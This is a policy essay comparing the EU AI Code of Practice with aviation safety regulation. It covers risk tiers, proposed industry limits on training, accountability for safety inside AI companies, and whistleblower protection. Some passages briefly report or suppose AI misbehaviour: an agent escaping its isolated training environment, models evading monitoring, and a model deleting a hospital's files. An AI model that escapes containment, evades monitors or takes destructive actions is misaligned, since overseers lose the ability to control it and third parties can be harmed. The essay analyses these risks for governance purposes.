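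Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to say how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The signatory must define tiers for each systemic risk based on the model's capabilities, and may also include the model's tendencies or its own risk estimates. A capability is closer to what aviation calls a hazard than to a consequence. Like the wind, a model's skill at biology can help or harm depending on the circumstances, and a capability tier measures that skill rather than the resulting harm.

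The EU Code of Practice requires at least one risk tier above the level a model has reached, so a signatory whose model reaches the top tier must add a higher one. A model that reaches a tier can still go on the market with the safeguards the signatory has matched to that tier. The intolerable region of aviation's risk matrix is stricter, because no manager can accept a risk while it remains there.

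The Code requires signatories to use tiers for four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They may use other criteria for other risks. OpenAI's public summary for the Code gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, so it appears to fall short of Measure 4.1, though the unredacted version may include them.

When signatories apply their criteria they must include a safety margin, which has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

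- **The model** may become more capable after the assessment.
- **The assessment** may have missed abilities that better testing would have drawn out, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
- **The safeguards** may fail because somebody gets around them or switches them off.

Suppose a tier begins where a model can complete 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and outside testers have usually scored ten percentage points higher with the company's models than its own staff did. The company might then treat 40 per cent in its own tests as the threshold. The Code requires this safety margin to be "appropriate" but gives no figure or formula, so a company could also argue for a threshold of 48 per cent.

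Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing a model, selling it or using it itself only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the signatory must take steps such as delaying the release, restricting access or recalling the model.

Under the EU Code of Practice, each signatory writes and justifies its own criteria for accepting a risk. The Code sets no numerical limit on harm. For each model, the signatory's Model Report must describe the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold. These details could help the AI Office notice later that a decision is out of date.

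Airlines also set their own criteria. ICAO calls the acceptability of risk "always a business, executive decision" and gives examples of rules a company might adopt, such as accepting a 3C risk for only one month or 50 flight hours with extra precautions. The law limits this freedom by forbidding an airline to fly an aircraft it knows to be unairworthy, whatever risk rating its managers give. Much of what an airline might otherwise decide is also already settled, including how rarely a critical part of an aircraft may fail.

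The Code has no middle region either: a systemic risk is acceptable or it is not, and no measure requires a signatory to keep reducing an acceptable risk while reduction remains cheap. The nearest thing to ALARP is a recital in which signatories recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art measures. That standard depends on the best practice in the field, whereas ALARP compares the cost of one more safeguard with the harm it would prevent, and can therefore require a company to do something that none of its competitors does.

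### One hypothetical risk, three answers

This case and its numbers are hypothetical. A company wants to release a model that gives good help with laboratory biology. Its analysts estimate a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that somebody will use the model to cause an outbreak that kills 10,000 people and would not otherwise have happened. In tests, the model scored just below the company's biology tier, even with the safety margin added. The company could halve the risk by adding a filter that costs £600,000 a year.

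On the matrix, ten thousand deaths are catastrophic. No such outbreak is known to have occurred, so the likelihood is "improbable" and the rating is 2A, which is tolerable. A manager could accept the risk without the filter.

**ALARP.** The chance is well below HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, so the risk is tolerable here too and the company must consider the filter. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 a year (10,000 divided by 100,000), and the filter would halve it. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, roughly the figure used in British government appraisals, the filter is worth £100,000 a year. It costs six times that, so if "grossly more" means more than ten times, the company must install it.

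**The capability tier.** The model is below the tier, so the company treats the risk as acceptable and releases the model without the filter.

Two small changes to the case pull the answers further apart.

| | Matrix alone | ALARP | Capability tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | Tolerable; a manager may accept it | Release with the filter | Release without the filter |
| The model scores slightly higher and reaches the tier | No change | No change | No release until every safeguard for that tier is ready |
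| Other experts put the chance at 1 in 1,000 a year | No change, unless somebody moves the likelihood to "remote", which makes the risk intolerable | Over the limit, even with the filter | No change |

The tier method does not need the probability, so it is the only one that works when experts disagree about that probability by a factor of a hundred. It is also the only one that lets the company ignore a cheap and useful filter because of a test score. Under ALARP the company would find the filter, but that result is only as reliable as the probability estimate behind it. HSE also designed its limit for accidents at a single industrial site. An authority might well set a lower limit for 10,000 deaths, and even the original risk could then be intolerable.

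Under the Code, a signatory would have both the risk tier and an estimate of the risk. It must consider the estimate when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code does not specify how much weight to give the estimate relative to the tier.

### Can anyone put numbers on these risks?

In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox published the best-known criticism of risk matrices, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of hazards, and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He also found that when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random ones.

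ICAO's table can easily produce such a reversal. Suppose an airline draws the line between "remote" and "improbable" at one event in ten million flights. One kind of accident happens 1.1 times in ten million flights and kills two people, so it is 3A and intolerable. Another happens 0.9 times and kills 200, so it is 2A and tolerable. Over ten million flights, the intolerable hazard kills 2.2 people on average and the tolerable one kills 180. This happens because the top severity level starts at a few deaths and has no upper limit. That matters more for AI than for aviation, since even the largest aircraft holds only several hundred people, while a pandemic could kill millions.

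Aviation has kept the matrix because any employee can use it, a paper template is enough, and a manager can see at a glance whether a precaution has helped. But ICAO's guide warns that the method is harder to use well than it looks. ICAO has also been studying alternatives. Its *SRM Methods Overview and analysis based on systems thinking* (2026) records that the ICAO Safety Management Panel kept about half a dozen methods for further analysis.

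Replacing words with numbers would fix the reversals, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that nobody can supply the numbers for extinction caused by AI. Forecasters normally rely on a record of similar events or a tested theory of how the event comes about. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view neither exists here, which leaves only personal opinion. Forecasts differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion did little to bring their estimates closer.

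In 2024, the AI governance researchers Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued that limits on risk itself are more principled than limits on capability, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended that companies first decide how much risk is too much, use that to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the thresholds when deciding about a particular model. The Code resembles this advice, except that signatories need not state the underlying limit on risk. Anderljung was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code.

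Nuclear engineering offers some evidence for both sides. In 1975, when no commercial reactor had ever had a core melt, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the chance of one at about 1 in 20,000 a year per reactor. It broke the accident into smaller failures of pumps, valves and operators, many of which had happened before and been recorded. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, but they supported the method, and regulators still use it. An analyst could break the outbreak down in the same way, into the number of people who want to cause one, the share who would use the model and the difference its help would make. Some of these quantities can be studied, but the first depends on human intentions, which have no equivalent of a valve's failure rate.

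Still, a company that rates a risk "unlikely" in a qualitative matrix is also guessing its probability, and two companies can use the word for probabilities a thousand times apart without the AI Office noticing. A wide numerical range with its assumptions written down would be more useful to the AI Office, even if the middle of the range is wrong.

### What companies accept, and how rivals change it

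The companies' frameworks contain very few such numbers. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model at its High threshold, and Google DeepMind leaves the judgment to an internal body. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes figures for severity, but the company does not state what probability of that harm would be low enough.

xAI went further in its framework of August 2025. It set as a condition for deployment that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, and that it should be dishonest less than half the time on a test of whether models lie under pressure. An outsider can check figures like these, but they say little about how much harm would follow. Someone determined to get a dangerous answer can ask twenty times.

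The three companies compared earlier also have clauses that let them respond to what rivals do. OpenAI can relax its safeguards, Google DeepMind can relax its security, and Anthropic can relax its promise to delay development.

The reasoning behind such clauses is stronger in AI than it would be in aviation. If one airline neglects its brakes, it is no less dangerous for another to do the same. But if anyone can already get help with a weapon from one company's unprotected model, a second company prevents little harm by refusing to help. On this view, the relevant risk is the danger a release adds to what already exists. The Code accepts this argument in one place, where it says a signatory need not protect a model against theft if a more capable one is freely available to download.

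The argument fails for other risks. A model that escapes its developer's control is a new danger, however many uncontrolled models already exist. When several companies have the same clause, the least careful of them also lowers the standard for all the others. OpenAI requires its safeguards to stay stronger than the rival's, but this does not help much if the rival has almost none. And each company judges for itself whether a rival's model is equally dangerous, when it has a commercial reason to find that it is.

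Measure 4.1 contains no exception for competition. A signatory has to show that the risks from its own model are acceptable. But it writes the criteria itself, so it could try to include a comparison with rivals, and the AI Office would have to decide whether that was a sufficient justification.

### The proposals for shared limits

In November and December 2026, leaders of two companies discussed setting the limit jointly, as another way to deal with the problem of rivals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, began by publishing a record of how well successive OpenAI models predict text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the model's loss. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens (pieces of text), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token, given the text before it. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty is, on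 average, the same as in a choice between two equally likely continuations.

In a proposal quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki suggested that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone was a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki also predicted further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity falls to between about 0.68 and 0.7. In effect, the proposal would be an if-then commitment for the whole industry, triggered by a measure of training instead of a dangerous capability.

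On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) summarised two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company must show that it has enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argued that the rules must be shared so that careful companies do not fall behind. They gave the example of OpenAI's pause in September, after an AI agent escaped from its isolated training environment, and said the pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

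Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, offered to work on shared measures, and agreed that the industry must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. But he saw three problems with using loss as a limit, which the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网, 2026) describes in detail.

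The most basic problem with limiting loss is that loss covers only the first stage of training, when a model learns from text, and misses what the model gains afterwards through reinforcement learning. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, but Anthropic scores their overall capability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also warned that a company could easily make its loss look worse without making the model any weaker. And a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its own reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents.

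Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. For example, a word with a total loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4 if it is one token but about 2.7 if it is two, though the model has predicted it equally well. A limit that ignored this difference would therefore stop Anthropic earlier. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, judged that a simple perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing development. They agreed that companies could game it, though less easily than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it uses a concrete measure.

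Besides loss, Kaplan suggested tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, a commentary on the exchange, likewise argued that progress in monitoring and AI's share of the work on new models deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. These measures relate more directly to the danger that both companies describe, but they are harder to compare between companies than a single number from training.

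If companies agreed on a limit, the clauses about rivals would lose most of their justification. Altman and Brockman have not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

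## Who answers for safety inside the company?

A limit on acceptable risk is useful only if someone in the company must apply it, even when a launch is late and customers are waiting. Aviation law gives that duty to one named person, who must also control the funding. Frontier AI developers usually divide it among executives, committees and a board, and the Code encourages this division.

### One person who controls the money

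US aviation law calls the person who answers for safety the accountable executive. Under section 5.25 of the federal aviation rules, reproduced in LegalFix's *Designation and responsibilities of required safety management personnel*, this person must have final authority over the operations covered by the company's certificate, control the money and staff for them, and keep ultimate responsibility for their safety. A chief executive can meet these conditions, but a safety director who needs someone else to approve a budget can't. Since 2024 the rules have covered charter operators, air-tour companies and some manufacturers as well as airlines.

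Under Section 5.23 (amended text on CustomsMobile), as in Annex 19, managers other than the accountable executive may accept a risk if the company has given them that authority. An airline might let its head of maintenance accept the risk of postponing a minor repair, but refer any risk that could destroy an aircraft to the accountable executive. ICAO's manual separates responsibilities, which people can delegate, from accountability, which they can't. If a manager accepts the remaining risk of mistyped take-off weights and turns out to be wrong, the accountable executive still has to answer for it.

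EU law requires an air operator to have an accountable manager, under point ORO.GEN.210 of Regulation 965/2012. Britain kept this rule when it left the EU. Under UK CAA's *ORO.GEN.210 Personnel requirements*, the accountable manager must have the authority to ensure that the operator can finance all its activities and carry them out lawfully, and must set up and maintain an effective management system. UK CAA's *ORO.AOC.135 Personnel requirements* lists four areas whose heads rank below this manager: flight operations, crew training, ground operations and airworthiness. According to guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, the operator's documents should name all these people and include a statement, signed by the accountable manager, that the operator will follow the rules.

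The safety manager runs the safety management system from day to day, collects reports, helps other managers analyse risks and tells the accountable manager how the system is performing. *Organisation Requirements for Air Operations* (2014), a set of training slides on the EU rules, calls the safety manager the "unique focal point for safety management". But the head of flight operations still has to deal with the hazards of flight operations.

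The EU's binding rule for airlines doesn't mention a safety manager. EASA explains that appointing one is a way to meet the rule's objective, and a small operator's accountable manager may do both jobs. US law is stricter and normally requires an airline to have a full-time director of safety.

A safety manager who does not control the budget needs to be heard by someone who does. The UK CAA's *CAMO.A.305 Personnel requirements* therefore guarantees that the people in charge of safety and compliance at organisations that manage aircraft maintenance have direct access to the accountable manager. Without that access, a warning about rushed maintenance might have to go through the manager responsible for the rush.

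The authority also has a say over who holds these posts. In the EU, an operator needs prior approval to change its accountable manager, but not its safety manager unless the same person holds both posts. US federal rules (eCFR) require an airline's senior operational managers to be qualified through training, experience and expertise. The airline must notify the aviation authority within ten days of any change or vacancy in those posts.

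### Who decides at three AI companies

Anthropic comes closest to having an accountable person. Its policy creates a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions about developing and releasing models, reviews major contracts, monitors whether safety work has enough resources and resolves questions about what the policy means. For each Risk Report, the company's experts write a draft and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then decide together whether the assessment is good enough and what to do with the models. The policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them.

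Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust hear about the decision afterwards. Anthropic designed the Trust to be independent of its investors, and its five trustees elect some of the company's directors. However, the board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report in advance if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from everyone else's. The chief executive and the officer approve the text that makes this argument, so they have some influence over whether they need the board's and the Trust's approval.

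The officer has also held another senior job. In 2024 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer who later wrote Anthropic's reply on loss limits, took over the post from Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer, according to AI Productivity. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, still counted the chief science officer among those with a veto under the 2026 version of the policy. The officer approves releases, as an accountable executive would in aviation, and looks after the safety system, as a safety manager would. The post therefore combines a role that is supposed to be close to the business with one that is more useful at some distance from it.

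OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and consists of leaders from across the company, who may include people responsible for building the models. AI News reported that the group can propose a delay as well as stronger protections. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI also uses the group's recommendations when it documents, under the Code, why a model's risks are acceptable.

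The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the chief executive on safety, and OpenAI (2025) described it as having the authority to delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member when the board created the committee in May 2024, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's corporate restructuring, on terms that let the committee halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it. Public officials rarely shape safety posts at AI companies, though this one was enforcing the law on charities and companies.

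A formal power to overrule may be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board. The dispute was about his candour with the board rather than a particular release, but a committee considering stopping a popular model would face some of the same pressure.

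At Google DeepMind, groups make the decisions. According to Google (2026), a forum called Launch Review approves model releases, and an AGI (artificial general intelligence) Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, complements it. Google DeepMind's framework also lets "the appropriate governance function" approve a low-risk release to a few trusted testers without a full assessment.

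Earlier versions of the framework named some of these bodies, including an AGI Safety Council. Shane Legg, the company's chief AGI scientist, was leading it in 2025, so research and safety overlapped there as well. The outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found the governance section that the company added in April 2026 thin. Google's management and Alphabet's board can overrule a launch forum, as management and the board could in any company. But a forum has no budget of its own, and its members can change from one meeting to the next, so it is a poor substitute for an accountable executive.

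### Four roles under the Code

Measure 8.1 of the Code requires signatories to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. It lists four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that satisfies the measure.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the described arrangement | Nearest post at an airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board, or an independent council | None required by the SMS rules |
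| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product, and managers below them | Heads of flight operations, maintenance and so on |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, assessing risks and following how well the process works | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product | Safety manager |
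| Assurance | Checking independently whether the process is adequate | Internal auditors, with outside help where appropriate | Compliance monitoring |

The arrangement resembles the "three lines" model that banks use, in which business units are responsible for their own risks, a separate risk department monitors them, and auditors check both. The heads of research and product are likewise responsible for the risks in their areas, so they can't leave safety to the safety team. A head of product who wants to add a network-scanning tool, for example, is also responsible for the danger it creates.

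The independence rule is the strictest part. An executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also be responsible for the activities that create the risk. If Anthropic's chief science officer runs its research, Anthropic would need another executive for this role to use the arrangement the Code describes. It may have one, since it puts legal requirements that go beyond its policy into separate documents. A signatory may also organise itself differently and argue that its version meets Measure 8.1. In small and medium-sized companies, a single board member can hold the main responsibility for oversight, and the monitoring executive may have other duties.

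The Code has an equivalent for nearly every aviation safety post except the top one. It doesn't require any single executive to combine final authority, control of the money and responsibility for the result. A signatory must show the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. But the framework can describe the responsible posts without naming the people in them, and the company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to replace anybody.

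Under Measure 8.2, the company's management bodies must oversee whether the people with these four responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Safety researchers need computing power to test a frontier model, train smaller models for experiments or run a second model as a monitor, and they compete for it with the teams building the next product.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that much and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, had just resigned, saying it had sometimes struggled for computing power. Measure 8.2 would have required the board to consider whether the team had enough, but the measure sets no minimum, so the board could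 have decided that the team did.

An accountable executive in aviation has less room to blame others for a shortage of resources. If the safety office can't afford software to analyse flight data, the executive who refused the money, or appointed the manager who refused it, also answers for any warnings missed as a result.

### What happens after a failure

Suppose the developer launches its new network-scanning tool, and the model deletes files on a hospital's servers. This case shows how the two arrangements differ.

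With four roles, an inquiry might find that the head of product owned the risk and relied on the chief risk officer's assessment. The chief risk officer had called the launch hasty but had no power to stop it. The board committee had received a summary that mentioned "some residual concerns", and the auditors had confirmed that the company followed its process. Each did roughly what their role required, but the files were still lost. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible.

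At a company with an accountable executive, that person might know less about the launch than any of the four. But ignorance is a poor excuse, because the executive is responsible for having a system that passes such warnings up. The executive therefore has a reason to ask about them before the launch. The authority also has one person to call, who can't say that another department controls the budget.

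Before the launch, though, the Code's four roles may work better. In aviation, an accountable executive with customers waiting can hear the safety manager's objection, accept the risk and carry on without anyone else's agreement. Under the Code, the chief risk officer doesn't run the product and has less to gain from the launch, and the board committee can hear the objection while there is still time to act on it. But Measure 8.1 doesn't give the chief risk officer a veto, and whether the committee hears the objection depends on how the company passes on bad news.

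Concentrating control in one executive creates a risk in AI that it doesn't create in aviation. The head of an airline can make bad decisions but can't use the fleet in secret, whereas an executive with unrestricted access to a very capable model might be able to use it secretly. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry for when AI can automate AI research include controls that even a company's chief executive can't get around. A developer could still have an accountable executive for releases, as long as that person can't switch off the model's safeguards.

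Naming one accountable person does not guarantee that this person will face consequences. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, before US law required manufacturers to have an SMS. Boeing's board removed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, who later paid $1 million to settle charges that he had misled investors. US prosecutors charged only one person with a crime, a technical pilot named Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him. An SMS would have given investigators a named executive to question, but the accountable executive rules contain no special punishment for that person. The authority still relies mainly on penalties against the company and its certificate.

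The AI Act's fines also fall on the company and can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The people in the four roles would mainly risk their jobs and reputations, unless some other law applied to them.

In British banking, a company can divide responsibilities among its managers, and individuals can still be penalised for failing in theirs. Under rules that have applied to banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and a regulator approves the person before they take the post. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts. The regulator fined the bank, and in 2023 it also fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the main supplier was ready. Although Abarca did not run the bank,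 the regulator knew in advance which part of the work he was responsible for.

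## Can staff report a safety problem without being punished?

An accountable executive can act only on hazards that someone reports, and the person who knows most about a hazard is often the one who nearly caused an accident. The first officer who typed 62 tonnes instead of 72 could have corrected the figure and kept quiet. To encourage such reports, aviation authorities give up some of their power to punish the people who file them. The rules for AI developers mostly protect employees who accuse the company of wrongdoing, rather than those who report their own mistakes.

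### What EU law promises a pilot

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires certain aviation workers to report events that may pose a significant risk to safety, normally within 72 hours. They include captains, air traffic controllers, mechanics who release aircraft to service, and the ground staff who fuel and load them. Every company must also run a voluntary reporting system for anything else that looks dangerous. If the law made people report their own errors and then let employers punish them, reports would become rarer or less honest. The regulation's recitals therefore describe reporting as depending on trust between the reporter and whoever collects the reports.

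Article 2 defines just culture as one in which people "are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions" that match their experience and training. Such a culture does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Because the definition takes experience into account, an employer might judge a new first officer differently from a captain with 10,000 flying hours for the same mistake.

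Article 16 turns this definition into duties for employers and states. An employer may not treat employees or contractors worse because of what a reporter has disclosed, whether they are the reporter or someone the report mentions, such as the captain who noticed the wrong weight. The state must not start proceedings over an unintended breach of the law if it learned of the breach only through the report. If disciplinary or administrative proceedings begin anyway, nobody may use the report against the reporter or anyone it mentions.

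These protections do not apply to wilful misconduct, or to a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk", together with a profound failure of professional responsibility, that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. A pilot who mistypes a weight would clearly keep the protections, but one who skips the double calculation to save time, knowing it is compulsory, may well lose them.

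The protection also doesn't override national criminal law or stop an injured passenger from suing. Someone who had a duty to report an event and deliberately didn't loses the protection, even if a colleague's report mentions them.

Much of the regulation deals with the practical reasons people keep quiet. Each company must appoint someone to handle reports independently, and other staff may see names only when an investigation absolutely requires it. National databases must not contain any personal details. The company must also regularly tell staff what it has done about the problems they reported, since people who see results have more reason to report again.

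Every company must also write internal rules on how just culture works there, after consulting staff representatives. A national body can ask to review these rules before they take effect. A pilot who thinks the airline demoted her because of a report can complain to that body, and the airline may not penalise her for complaining.

### Two American schemes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

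The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation authority, agreed to fund a system for reporting safety problems and asked NASA to run it, because NASA neither enforces the rules nor investigates accidents. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Anyone can send in a report, and an analyst removes details that could identify the sender. To encourage reports, the FAA will normally not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for an inadvertent violation they report within ten days, although it may still record the violation.

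NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. It has received over 2.3 million and issued more than 8,150 safety alerts based on them. Of the 8,846 reports it received in February 2026, 4,695 came from airline and air-taxi pilots and only 260 from mechanics.

The other scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), works inside a company. A committee made up of a manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector reads each report and tries to agree on what to do. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the agency takes no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts. The company can't use the report to discipline the employee either, though it may act on facts it learned independently. The committee can require retraining, which should stay out of the employee's personnel file. The committee excludes reports of reckless or intentional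 violations, and of conduct that appears to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification.

ASAP is voluntary, and FAA (2022) counted 62 of 94 large airlines with a programme. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes a shared database that held about 12,000 ASAP reports from business aviation and more than ten times as many from airlines. Any US company that must have SMS must also have a confidential reporting channel. According to the FAA's *About ASAP*, this channel has to be open to all employees, whereas an ASAP covers only the groups named in its agreement.

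### Reported openly, then convicted

On 12 April 2013, in Swiss airspace, the pilot of a Ryanair Boeing 737 asked to climb without giving a call sign. The controller did not ask who was calling and cleared a different Ryanair aircraft to climb, whose pilot ignored the message. The first pilot climbed anyway, towards a TAP Airbus. A warning system on the ground detected the conflict, and both crews took evasive action. The aircraft came within 1.5 kilometres horizontally and 198 metres vertically of each other. The prescribed distances were 9.26 kilometres and about 305 metres.

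Nobody was hurt. Skyguide, the controller's employer, said in a statement that the controller and one of the pilots reported the incident openly and that their reports led to the investigations (ATC Network, *Federal Court rejects appeal by air traffic controller*).

Prosecutors then brought a criminal case. A federal court convicted the controller of negligent disruption of public transport and imposed a suspended penalty of 18,000 Swiss francs. The Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction in June 2019, holding that controllers must anticipate other people's mistakes and that such a large loss of separation was itself a clear sign of danger.

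*Conviction of air traffic controller* (2019), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, criticised the lower court for relying solely on the accident investigators' analysis when it assessed the risk of a collision. Investigators work to prevent the next accident, not to decide guilt. If their findings go straight to prosecutors, anyone who helps the investigators may be supplying evidence against themselves.

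Skyguide made clear that the controller's job was safe, but the state did not offer the same protection. The EU regulation did not apply in 2013, and it might not have changed this if it had. It does not override national criminal law, and it covers only breaches that the authorities discover solely through a report. In this case, the warning system had also detected the conflict.

A second Swiss controller voluntarily reported an incident in which one aircraft took off and another had to abandon its take-off on a different runway. A district court acquitted him, a higher court convicted him and the federal court overturned the conviction, according to ATC Network's *Appeal by air traffic controller approved by Federal Tribunal*. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, reports that the case lasted more than eight years. It adds that the acquittal rested mainly on how the judges assessed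 the danger, so it gave little assurance to other controllers deciding whether to report.

### What the Code asks for

Measure 8.3 of the Code requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. They must take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk approach it in a reasoned and balanced way. Samwald and colleagues then list seven examples of indicators that a company has such a culture:

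- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the framework clearly to staff.
- Staff can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them.
- Incentives and independence discourage the people who assess risk from taking too much of it.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework.
- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports.
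- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find.
- The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

The last item defines retaliation broadly, to include dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad evaluations and a hostile workplace. But it covers only employees who give information to the authorities. An employee who raises the same concern with the head of research has to rely on the vaguer items above it.

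An airline that punishes a pilot for an honest report breaks Article 16, but a signatory that lacks one of the indicators listed in Measure 8.3 has not necessarily broken that measure. The indicators are only examples, and the signatory could offer the AI Office other evidence of a healthy culture.

The survey and the use of channels are still good choices, because they show whether staff trust the system and not merely whether the company has one. But a fall in the number of reports can have several causes. *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) recorded 210 reports in January and 146 in June in an ASAP for smaller operators run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF). ACSF thought that the season and better compliance might explain the fall, but so might a loss of participation. If a developer's staff file fewer reports each year, an anonymous survey could help explain why.

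Outside evaluators are promised firmer protection from retaliation than employees. Under Measure 3.5, their access to models comes with a ban on both legal and technical retaliation. Technical retaliation would presumably include cutting off a tester's account. The ban protects testers who follow the company's published disclosure procedure and do not deliberately disrupt the model's availability, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. Measure 8.3 contains nothing as definite for the company's own engineers, who usually know far more than outside testers.

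### What protects AI staff now

In the EU, most of the protection comes from general law. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, known as the Whistleblower Directive, protects workers, contractors and others who report breaches of certain EU laws if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. If the dispute goes to court, the employer has to prove that a dismissal or demotion had nothing to do with the report.

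The EU Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches only since 2 August 2026, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains, although some were already covered under product safety or privacy law. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that, until then, staff had no legal protection if their report broke a non-disclosure agreement.

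The AI Office opened its own whistleblowing channel in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) says that three staff members receive the reports, and that the AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven days and report back within three months, or six at most. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in AI companies, advised the Commission on the channel's policies and liked the result, but cautioned that its capacity for enforcement was still unproven.

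These safeguards are weaker because most researchers at the largest signatories work in the United States. AIWI notes that an employee in California can use the AI Office's tool but gets no EU protection against retaliation.

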